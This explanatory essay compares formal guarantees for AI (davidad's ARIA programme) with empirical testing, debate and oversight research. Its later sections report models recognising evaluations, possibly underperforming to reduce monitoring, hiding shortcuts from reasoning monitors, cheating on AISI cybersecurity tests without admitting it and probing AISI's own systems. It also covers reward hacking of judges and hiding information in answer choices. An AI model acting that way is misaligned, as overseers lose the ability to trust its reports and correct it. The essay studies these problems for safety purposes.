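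*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias among 86 Python programmers who judged AI-written assertions, which are short statements of conditions that a function's result must satisfy. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. In the paper's example, a function looks for two numbers in a list that are closer than some threshold. The AI's assertion ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject the right answer for the list 5, 5.

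Suppose three reviewers check a specification with 200 rules, five of them wrong, and perform as these programmers did. If they err independently, there is a 13% chance (0.51³) that all three miss a given wrong rule, and so about a 49% chance that together they catch all five. At least one reviewer would also object to about 116 of the 195 correct rules.

Real reviewers would have more time than the programmers, who spent about five minutes on each function, and would know the subject better. But they might also share blind spots, as AI critics do. Google has a further advantage because people use its code every day and run into errors that the reviewers missed. Daily use doesn't expose errors in a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe.

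People can misunderstand even a short specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a two-line specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated method found the gap by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected them. Across the whole evaluation, automated checks found five faulty or mislabelled specifications that human labellers had missed.

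### Errors around the proof

Specialists in software verification make such mistakes too. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They searched the verified protocols for more than eight months and found no errors, although mature unverified systems have many.

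Elsewhere in the three systems, they found 16 bugs. Two were in the specifications, three in the verification tools and 11 in the "shim layer", which connects the verified program to the network and the disk. One system assumed a reliable network but sent its messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. When an old update arrived a second time, the server could apply it again and overwrite newer data. The proof was valid, but it relied on what davidad would call an unsound world model.

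The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, the length at which davidad's imagined critic expects people to fail. But the study also supports davidad, because the proofs apparently eliminated a notoriously difficult class of error and left people a small area to examine. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for that area, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### When AI writes the specification

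In davidad's workflow an AI helps to draft the specification, so reviewers also have to catch the AI's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on writing formal specifications. Each model was given a task in ordinary language and a program that might or might not perform it. If the program is wrong, verification against a faithful specification should fail.

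Each model wrote a specification that the researchers could confirm as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. GPT-5.5 wrote 727 specifications that the software could read, and 33 of them let a faulty program pass. In 27 of those 33, the model had apparently based the specification on what the program did instead of what the task required. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and they could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, so its true success rate may be higher.

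The 27 misled specifications are a good reason to settle the specification before training a controller. An AI that sees the controller while writing the rules may describe what the controller already does. If it can also revise the rules after a failed proof, it may change them to fit the controller.

A proof can also succeed when the specification is too weak. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an AI-written specification for a program that switches letters between upper and lower case. Verification software accepted the program without errors, but the specification requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every lower-case letter into Q would satisfy it. The specification also excludes inputs such as "+", which the real program handles correctly.

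Omissions are another danger. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking software, the developer reviewed the specification instead of reading the code line by line. The AI added correct rules that the developer had not stated, but it sometimes dropped whole sections without warning once specifications grew beyond a few pages.

AI reviewers catch some of these errors. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), language models judged 405 questions about possible errors in generated specifications and were right 64% of the time. They flagged too many errors, so they are useful for directing human attention but too unreliable to make the final decision.

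### Asking people about cases

People seem to do better when they judge concrete cases. Lahiri points out that removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. TiCoder looks for inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs, then prompts the user to judge whether a particular output is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, participants correctly evaluated 84% of the AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it.

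*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies a similar idea to rules about behaviour over time. The user labels examples of what a robot might do and, when able, answers questions in plain language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that conflicts with it. If each label halved the candidates, 20 labels would be enough to pick one formula out of a million.

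However, the right formula has to be among the candidates. The grid company's engineers might approve every example they saw without ever seeing an evening when the load revealed which houses were empty. The elicitors in davidad's 2022 design were meant to find such cases, but they can miss them too.

Proof attempts can also help find errors in specifications. *AuXSpec* (2026) checked 300 reference problems by human review and by trying to prove theorems about them. Of the 14 problems with specification errors, only three turned up in both checks.

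Explanations have a worse record than examples. Kaufman and colleagues found that comments in ordinary language did not help programmers overall, and that poor comments could make them less accurate but more confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking facts with an AI assistant relied on it too much when it showed them its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed them only search results and evidence.

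This matters for Drexler's model too, because the managers learn about each plan partly from AI critics. A critic that shows them the measurements of liver damage gives them evidence to judge, whereas a report of "safe, 95% confident" encourages them to accept the conclusion without thinking.

ARIA has made such interfaces a separate part of its programme. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann argues that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must audit these carefully. Ammann wants tools that let people move between informal intentions, diagrams and formal text, and that help them state knowledge that is partial or spread among several people. Other tools would find edge cases and hidden assumptions, record where each choice came from, and show people what most needs checking. Together, the tools are meant to let a small human team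 steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. The experiments suggest that tools for finding revealing cases should take priority over tools that paraphrase formulas.

### Judging an argument

Debate instead assumes that people who cannot judge an answer can judge an argument about it. A dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding a flaw in the argument. Suppose an AI, Alice, uses 100 smaller claims to argue that a program is safe, and one of them is false. If her opponent, Bob, cannot work out which one, he has a 1% chance of challenging the false claim, so Alice usually wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it has arisen in experiments.

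In their prover-estimator debate, Bob instead gives each smaller claim a probability. Alice must choose one claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. They break down that claim in the same way, until what remains is simple enough for a person to check. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice cannot show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and Bob wins. The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with a comparable amount of computation.

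The method errs on the side of caution, as a sound world model does, so it also rejects some true claims. If an argument needs 100 independent smaller claims to all be true, and Bob gives each a 99% probability, the chance that they all hold is only about 37%. Alice would gain little by disputing whether a claim deserves 99% or 100%. She needs a "stable" argument, one that survives small doubts, such as a case built on many overlapping tests.

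The theorem takes human answers to the final questions as given, just as a proof in davidad's design takes the world model as given. In an earlier version of the paper, the main theorem contained a mistake caused by the definition of stability. Three of the authors found the mistake and corrected the definition in the July 2026 version. Reviewers of a formal safety specification will likewise find it hard to spot a definition that looks right but is wrong.

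Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how well weaker AIs can oversee stronger ones. They used four games, in which an AI "guard" had to identify a liar in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find a hidden flaw in code, or stop another AI from escaping in a simulation. They rated the models' general ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in 11.

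The researchers then estimated the chance of successfully overseeing an AI 400 points stronger, if necessary through a chain of intermediate models that each oversee the next. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws and 9.4% for the escape game. Every step in a chain must succeed, so two steps that each succeed 72% of the time give about 52%. The rates fall further for stronger systems. Even debate would fail almost half the time, although the researchers assumed that the debaters would genuinely oppose each other.

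Those guards were all AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with human judges, who made 507 judgements in total. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject.

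Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not improve it. This supports the idea that people benefit from hearing an opponent. The judges still made many mistakes, since guessing would score 50%. When several people's answers were combined by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

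Judging is harder when developers train models on the judges' verdicts, because the models can learn what fools the judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded answers they knew to be correct.

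But this worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long criticisms. A critic can exploit such a bias like a loophole in a specification. People can at least check a specification for loopholes before training begins, but the judge's bias showed up only when the critic exploited it. The researchers could also measure the damage because mathematics problems, unlike plans for a new drug, have known answers.

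*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AI systems cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can check. The same approach could help people audit a formal specification. Two AIs could narrow their dispute to one evening on which the load reveals which houses are empty. The engineers would then only have to say whether that evening was acceptable, rather than read 200 rules.

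### Principles that a model interprets

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 and OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, are specifications in ordinary language, near the lower end of Dalrymple and colleagues' ladder. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why its models should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, its models should generally put safety first, meaning that they should not undermine appropriate human oversight. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI bases its guidance on faithfulness to human intent and argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

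Many more people can read and criticise these documents than could audit a formula. A reader who understands a rule's purpose can also follow it correctly even when it is badly worded. As *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns, a formal tool will apply a property as written, even if its user has misunderstood it. If the specification allowed it, a verifier would accept a care robot that prevents falls by keeping everyone in bed. A model that had learned why falls matter might refuse to do that.

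The same freedom allows a model to misread a sensible rule. No proof checker can compare "respect people's autonomy" with everything a model might do, and the model's explanation of the phrase may not match its behaviour. Anthropic says it puts human oversight first because its models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Its staff cannot find such flaws by rereading the constitution, so they have to test and monitor the model.

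## Modelling the world or testing the model: two kinds of safety evidence

Developers who test a model and engineers who verify a controller both want to conclude that an AI is safe enough to use, and both rely on an assumption that their method can't establish. The developers assume that their tests resemble deployment, and the engineers assume that their world model covers what can actually happen.

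### The two arguments

Suppose a company has built a general-purpose assistant that answers questions, writes programs and books travel. Its safety team holds 3,000 test conversations with the assistant and finds no serious harm. The argument for releasing it is:

1. The assistant did no serious harm in 3,000 test conversations.
2. The graders would have noticed serious harm.
3. The tests resemble deployment, both in what people ask and in how the assistant behaves.
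4. So serious harm will be rare in deployment.

If the premises are true, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about one conversation in 1,000 does serious harm. An assistant that holds a million conversations a day could still do serious harm in a thousand of them. The team would need about three million clean tests to lower that limit to one in a million.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Suppose the assistant always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 test conversations but 1 in 100 real ones. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests include no such request. The team would then put the failure rate at no more than 1 in 1,000, when the real rate is 1 in 100.

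The argument for the town's charging controller is:

1. In every situation the world model allows, the daily chance of an overload is below one in a million.
2. The world model contains reality, so it never rules out or understates anything that can happen.
3. The specification covers the harms that matter.
4. So the real chance of harm is below one in a million a day.

A checked proof establishes the first premise more firmly than any number of tests could. But if demand can really rise by 3 MW a minute and the model allows only 2 MW, the proof doesn't apply to the real town.

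Testing and proof miss different failures. A controller that misbehaves only when the load is exactly 87.316 MW would pass almost any set of tests, but no valid proof could show that it is safe at every load. Now suppose that a fault makes every charger restart at once when the clocks change. Nobody knows about the fault, so the model omits it and the proof succeeds. Engineers who tested the controller on real chargers for a year would see the fault twice, without having to anticipate it.

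### Davidad's case against finite tests

Davidad objects to evaluations mainly because they leave out nearly all the prompts a model could receive. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word prompts. Most are nonsense, but attackers have used nonsense strings to bypass a model's training.

He adds in his 2024 thesis that, besides sending prompts, users build scaffolding, meaning programs that call a model repeatedly, feed its answers back to it and connect it to other tools. There are even more possible scaffolds than prompts, and a developer can test only a few of them.

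In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can instead of following a fixed list of tests. This takes a lot of expert time, and even ingenious people can't try everything. Davidad concludes that developers can't rely on such methods to ensure safety, even in combination. He wants a guarantee instead, in which the world model would be the "root of trust", the part on which confidence in everything else depends.

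As davidad argues, no finite sample can rule out a failure at an untested point, but the same is true of crash tests and drug trials, which people reasonably rely on. Testing works well when a system's behaviour changes smoothly from one case to the next and the system does not react to being tested. The strength of davidad's objection therefore depends on how far AI models depart from those conditions.

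Someone also has to state the conditions that davidad's guarantee covers. For the cable, these are ranges for demand, weather and faults. For a general-purpose assistant, they would include every conversation anyone might have with it and whatever each user did next. Davidad's method is therefore hardest to apply to systems such as this, for which finite tests are also least adequate.

### Does a world model solve the problem or move it?

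In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a world model moves the problem without solving it. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool used by about a million programmers. A programmer states a property, such as that a sorting program's output must be in order, and the tool tries random inputs to find one that breaks it. The talk distinguishes the properties people want, the system's specification, the program that implements it, and the reality in which the program runs. There is a gap between each of these and the next, and a proof that the program meets its specification closes only one.

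An advocate of guaranteed safe AI still has to convince people that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on direct threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem. For the town's cable, the engineers might list a cold evening, a stuck meter, a bad software update and a hacker. They might then fit a separate switch that cuts the chargers' power above 98 MW. This would deal with several threats without needing a proof about the controller.

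Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that every safety method rests on assumptions, so it helps to write them down in a model that people can audit and revise together.

Moving a problem can be worthwhile if that makes it easier to work on. A grid engineer can dispute the claim "Demand never rises by more than 2 MW a minute" and use meter readings to refute it. "Our tests resemble deployment" is much vaguer. A formal model also lets software search for combinations of faults that a list of threats would miss. Twenty faults that are each harmless alone form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a verifier can examine them all.

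Threat modelling works better where nobody can write the equations. The engineers can consider a bribed employee and require two signatures for any change to the controller, even though they couldn't put a sound limit on how often employees take bribes. Threat modelling and world modelling overlap, because the world model also has to start from somebody's list of what could go wrong. The engineers then have to decide how much of that list is worth formalising, which may be most of it for the cable and very little for an assistant.

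Hatfield-Dodds also objects that it is impossible to reason formally about a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Even a small language model has billions of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating computer arithmetic as exact would make a proof easier but irrelevant, because rounding errors cause real bugs. Ammann largely agrees, and replies that guarantees about large models are not a goal of the approach.

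That answer limits what the guarantee can replace. The guarantee covers the solution that the gatekeeper lets through, but not the large model that produced it. If a company also sells that model as an assistant, the company still has to test the model. Hatfield-Dodds expects this to happen often, because machine learning will outperform explicit, verified software at many tasks, and people will want that performance.

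In the discussion below Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are needed. This is a fair criticism of the case as a whole, even if different people argue for feasibility and for need. Ammann's partial answer is that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and that securing power grids and software would reduce the damage a rogue AI could do. Another commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work the method could cover, but nobody in the discussion gave one.

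Hatfield-Dodds also thought runtime monitors were an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the real world behaves in a way the model allows for, and the monitor checks for signs that it doesn't. But the word "guaranteed" encourages the confusion. In the same discussion, a researcher who works on the approach called the word a misnomer and saw the method as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

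The harshest criticism was that the agenda was "vaporware", a product that people announce but never deliver. Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted, wanted a demonstration instead of more detailed posts. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests.

In the same comments, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argued the reverse, that the lack of a proof is itself a warning, because a powerful AI will probably find and exploit any weakness in a complex system that nobody has proved safe. That is a good reason to verify software that an AI might attack. But a powerful AI could also look for weaknesses in the world model, and a proof doesn't protect against those.

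### Reading knowledge out of a finished model

Developers can study a model's internals as well as its behaviour. The most ambitious form is eliciting latent knowledge, a problem the Alignment Research Center posed in 2021. The aim is to get a trained AI to report what it knows, including facts its developers have no other way to check.

Suppose the town's controller has learned from experience that a meter sticks in wet weather. On a rainy evening the meter reads 92 MW, but the activity inside the controller's network reflects the true load of 99 MW. The engineers train a second network, a reporter, to infer the load from that activity, using data from evenings when they know the true load.

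Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One reports the load the controller has worked out, and the other reports the load the engineers would infer from the meter. The two differ only when the engineers are mistaken, and the training data includes no evenings like that, because the engineers would have labelled them wrongly. The method therefore needs a version of the testers' premise, that what held in the cases people could check also holds in the cases they couldn't.

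Davidad thinks it is more feasible to build a world model that people understand than to extract knowledge from a finished policy. His verifier checks only what the policy would do, so nobody has to extract that knowledge.

However, the guarantee can't account for anything missing from the written model. If none of the engineers knows that the meter sticks, they will leave the fault out, and the proof will rest on false readings. An AI modeller might identify the fault and propose adding it, and the engineers could confirm the proposal by checking the meter in the rain. But if the AI identified the fault and withheld it, the engineers would face the original problem at an earlier stage.

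Davidad's preference still seems reasonable for a cable, where engineers need a limited set of facts and can check most of them against measurements. It is less persuasive for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can write down everything such a model has learned. Reading its internals, however imperfectly, may be the only way to discover some of it.

### What developers learned from testing in 2026

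Developers rarely rely on one kind of test. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns*, audits of Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour, study of its internals and simulated scenarios gave Anthropic no sign that the model was pursuing consistent hidden goals. Anthropic accepted that particular contexts could still trigger rare misbehaviour.

The quality of the tests varies too. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that small choices, such as the order of a question's possible answers, can change a safety score. Single-question tests also miss harm that builds up gradually. A model may handle the first message of a conversation well and the fifth badly.

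Better design can fix these faults, but a model that can detect when it is being tested is harder to deal with. Volkswagen's diesel cars showed the danger in 2015, when investigators revealed that the cars' software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found that a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in almost every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI are weakening.

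Suppose an assistant behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 95% of the team's 3,000 conversations. Only the other 150 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If it didn't fail in any of those 150, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, would be about 2%, which is 20 times the 0.1% limit the team thought it had.

A model that suspects a test may not behave differently, so this is a worst case. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google's model recognises evaluations much more often than its predecessors, but finds mixed evidence on how much that matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers can detect, and that a model could deliberately underperform to face less monitoring.

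Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic, for instance by basing scenarios on records of real internal work. But the most realistic test of an agent gives it real tools and internet access, with which it can do real damage. The more closely a test resembles deployment, the more it needs the safeguards that deployment would need. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access.

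Monitoring a model's written reasoning is one way around this problem, since the reasoning may reveal what the model's actions conceal. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its reasoning. The shortcuts it openly discussed fell by more than half, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Google therefore avoids training its models against its reasoning monitors.

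Even without such a penalty, a model's reasoning can leave out important steps. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating. Some wrote almost no reasoning about the step where they cheated. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI attributes the differences between models to training.

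Reasoning monitors may work best where the stakes are highest. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a monitor when it has a reason to, but evading it makes the model worse at hard tasks. If a harmful plan is difficult enough, the model may have to write it out. That protection will shrink as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that some of the relevant properties were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

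Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. Writing for METR, an outside group that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI, they thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

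An earlier METR review had a similar outcome. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but called several of the supporting claims weak and relied partly on weeks of deployment without a major incident. Deployment shows how a model behaves in real use, which other tests may not resemble. But a few weeks of this evidence can rule out only frequent failures, and the argument that a model's abilities are too limited for sabotage gets weaker as models become more capable.

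These findings support much of davidad's criticism of tests, but they don't show that his alternative could replace them. AISI states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, and Ammann does not consider guaranteed safe AI promising for chatbots. Developers of general-purpose assistants can currently choose only between better and worse empirical evidence.

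### Using both

Ammann recommends combining guaranteed safe AI with current methods in a portfolio, so that people have the best available protection whenever they need it. Hatfield-Dodds also wants formal verification in the portfolio, so the two disagree mainly about how much it can contribute.

Tests can check whether the world model that a proof relies on is accurate. The grid company's testers could look for any measurement that the world model rules out, as well as for evenings when the controller overloads the cable. A single rise of 3 MW in a minute would refute the model, even if the load stayed far below the limit. The engineers could then widen the model before the error caused any harm.

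Proofs, in turn, can make tests safer. In one of AISI's cheating experiments, a task had no solution because it was badly configured. The model kept trying, ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI said the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. Proving that a test environment's software offers no route to the internet would require modelling the software and hardware, but not human psychology or the AI's aims. In the discussion of Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds doubted that software security was an AI safety agenda. Incidents like AISI's suggest that software security is at least a large part of testing AI safely.

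Ammann compares guaranteed safe AI with AI control, which is research on getting useful work from a powerful model without assuming it is trustworthy. A verifier can help by limiting what the model can communicate. If eight charging schedules meet the specification, an AI could hide three bits of information in its choice among them. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, and no monitor would have to interpret its reasoning. Few practical tasks have exactly one acceptable answer, so engineers would more often have to limit the number of options.

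The two kinds of evidence also differ in who can check them. METR's October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Ammann argues that outsiders find it hard to trust a claim based on evaluations unless the developer shares sensitive data, whereas anyone can check a certificate without trusting the company that produced it. Outsiders would also need to know that the certificate belongs to the system in use, which Ammann hopes to ensure with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. A rival company or government could then use the certificate to confirm that a training run had stayed within an agreed limit on computing power, but not that the resulting model was honest, because nobody has a formal specification of honesty.

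A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can include both kinds of evidence. Davidad planned for ARIA's programme to contribute to AISI's work on safety cases for guaranteed safe AI. In a safety case for the town's cable, a certificate would support the claim that the controller meets its specification in the model. Meter readings would support the claim about how fast demand can rise, and a red team's failure to make the meter give false readings would support the claim that the readings are accurate. If the readings came from a single mild winter, the company could limit the controller to mild evenings until it had measured demand in cold weather.

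## ARIA's programme: the bet, the results and the change of course

A guaranteed controller for one town's cable does not stop a company elsewhere from building a dangerous agent. Davidad's answer was a bet that rival developers might agree to use their most powerful AI only inside guaranteed systems, if those systems arrived soon enough and earned enough along the way. In April 2024 ARIA put £59 million of its five-year budget of £800 million into showing that this was realistic. According to TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation.

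### An agreement that rivals might keep

The argument in davidad's 2024 thesis runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can use the most capable AI models to build systems with quantitative safety guarantees.
2. People can eventually use those systems to defend humanity against rogue AI, well enough to make unconstrained superhuman agents safe to release.
3. This will take less than 15 years.
4. In the meantime, guaranteed systems will earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would have earned.
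5. So rival developers could rationally agree to use powerful AI only inside guaranteed systems until then.

Davidad did not expect one programme to do all this, but he wanted it to change what people believed. He thought they expected the work to take 30 years and guaranteed systems to produce 3% of the value that unconstrained AI would. He thought a successful programme would move those expectations to 13 years and 6%, and that the true figures would then be about 10 years and 17%.

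A limit of 5% looks low, since few companies would give up 95% of their income. But the sacrifice is temporary, and an appendix to the thesis uses a simple game to show how much that matters. Two developers each choose guaranteed systems or mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both, and winning the race with mainstream AI that behaves well is worth 1. Developers who accept the restriction keep this share of the value:

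α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here *T* is the number of years the restriction lasts, α₀ is the share of value that guaranteed systems earn during those years, and γ is a discount factor, which makes later income count for less. Davidad based γ on the US interest rate at the time, 5.33%. At that rate, 51% of the value of a steady, endless income comes after the first 13 years. Developers who wait 13 years keep all of that, plus 6% of the other 49%, for a total of 54%.

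The payoffs also depend on the risk of an accident. The thesis argues that 50% is the "least confident" estimate for someone who doesn't know the risk of mainstream AI. Suppose the risk is 1% for guaranteed systems, and a developer who loses the race to well-behaved mainstream AI keeps 20% of the winner's value. Suppose also that a developer using guaranteed systems always loses to a rival using mainstream AI, but that two developers who both use guaranteed systems do equally well. One developer's payoffs are then:

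| | Rival uses guaranteed systems | Rival uses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses guaranteed systems | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Developer uses mainstream AI | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Each side does slightly better by showing restraint than by racing if its rival also shows restraint (0.53 against 0.50), but does better by racing if its rival races (0.30 against 0.10). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they expect to be alone. An agreement to show restraint can hold because neither side gains by breaking it alone.

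A longer wait breaks the agreement. If the restriction lasts 20 years and guaranteed systems earn 5%, mutual restraint is worth 0.38, which is still better than a race. But each developer could get 0.50 by cheating, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With a 30-year restriction and earnings of 3%, restraint is worth 0.23 and both developers would rather race. At earnings of 5%, the agreement holds for waits of up to about 14 years, which is close to the limit in davidad's argument.

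### What the agreement depends on

The result is fragile. If the wait is 13 years and earnings are 6%, restraint is the better choice only for a developer who thinks mainstream AI has at least a 47% chance of ending in an accident. In davidad's more hopeful case of 10 years and 17%, the threshold is 34%. A company that puts the risk at 10% would race in both cases.

Developers' patience matters just as much. If they discounted the future at 1% a year, a rate the thesis also considers, the hopeful case would need an accident risk of only about 9%. At 10% a year, restraint would be worth 0.48 and the agreement would fail even if the risk were 50%. Governments might be patient enough, but a company that has to repay investors soon might not be.

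Each developer must also trust the other. With the payoffs in the table, a developer should choose restraint only if it is at least 86% sure that its rival will do the same. In the hopeful case, 56% is enough. More rivals make this harder. If there are five and each has an independent 97% chance of choosing restraint, the chance that all five do is only 86%.

Davidad planned for this problem. He wanted the programme's basic tools to be open source partly so that they could support a worldwide system in which developers check certificates from one another's AI. But a certificate shows only that a particular system complies. A rival could still be running another system in secret, so an agreement would also need some way to track chips and data centres.

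The game also assumes that there is no third player, an assumption that ARIA later said had failed. Suppose powerful models are already public and create a 20% chance of disaster even if both developers keep the agreement. If the 50% risk of mainstream AI already includes this danger, the value of mutual restraint in the table falls from 0.53 to 0.43, and racing has the higher value.

### Three claims to refute

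Davidad divided the programme into three technical areas, and chose a sceptical claim for each to refute.

| Area | Sceptical claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications for things like power grids and epidemics |
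| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets such a specification would cost too much to be competitive | A trained controller that, in simulation, has a proven limit on its risk and performs better than controllers without one |
| Applications | Nobody would use such AI, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organisation that uses a guaranteed system in its daily operations |

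The first area covered theory, software, interfaces and social questions about acceptable risk, and its results would be public. The machine-learning work would go to a single British institution with strong security, which would keep most of its methods secret. Davidad wanted this secrecy because a recipe for making AI meet any specification would also help people who wanted to misuse AI. The application teams could own what they built.

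The final demonstration had to be in a field where full use of the technology would be worth billions of pounds. The guaranteed AI had to beat existing operations on performance and robustness.

### What the programme has produced

The programme has produced more in theory than in any other area. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, including work on certificates for neural networks, ways to combine different kinds of uncertainty, and diagrams that show how processes fit together. The University of Oxford received £682,000 for one of them, on the mathematics of probability. The rules that Capucci and Myers proved for joining certificates came out of this work. The projects were also supposed to define a common language together, but that was still an aim in May 2026. Ammann's 2026 thesis compares this ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which most business databases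 still use.

ARIA offered £14.2 million for the software and interfaces in February 2025 and expected to fund three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). Existing proof tools are designed for people who write text files. Ammann wants a database, designed for AI agents, that would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects. Many agents could work on their own copies at once, and the database would keep both their failed and successful attempts.

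Agents could also have to supply a proof with each claim they add. Suppose one agent proves that the town's backup controller can cut charging by 5 MW a minute. Others could then use that result without proving it again, and the database would not have to recheck everything whenever somebody added a fact. This could save a lot of computation in a model with millions of parts. However, every result would still depend on the axioms, so if an engineer made a mistaken assumption about demand, the error would carry over into the results that relied on it.

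Another product is Metron, a set of tests to measure how well AI can reason formally about realistic code. Galois, which specialises in software verification, is developing it with Kestrel Institute and Kry10. The tests work at several levels of detail, so that researchers can tell whether a model failed because it reasoned badly, lacked training or had poor tools. Metron should help address a weakness of existing tests, which use verified programs much smaller than the software people use.

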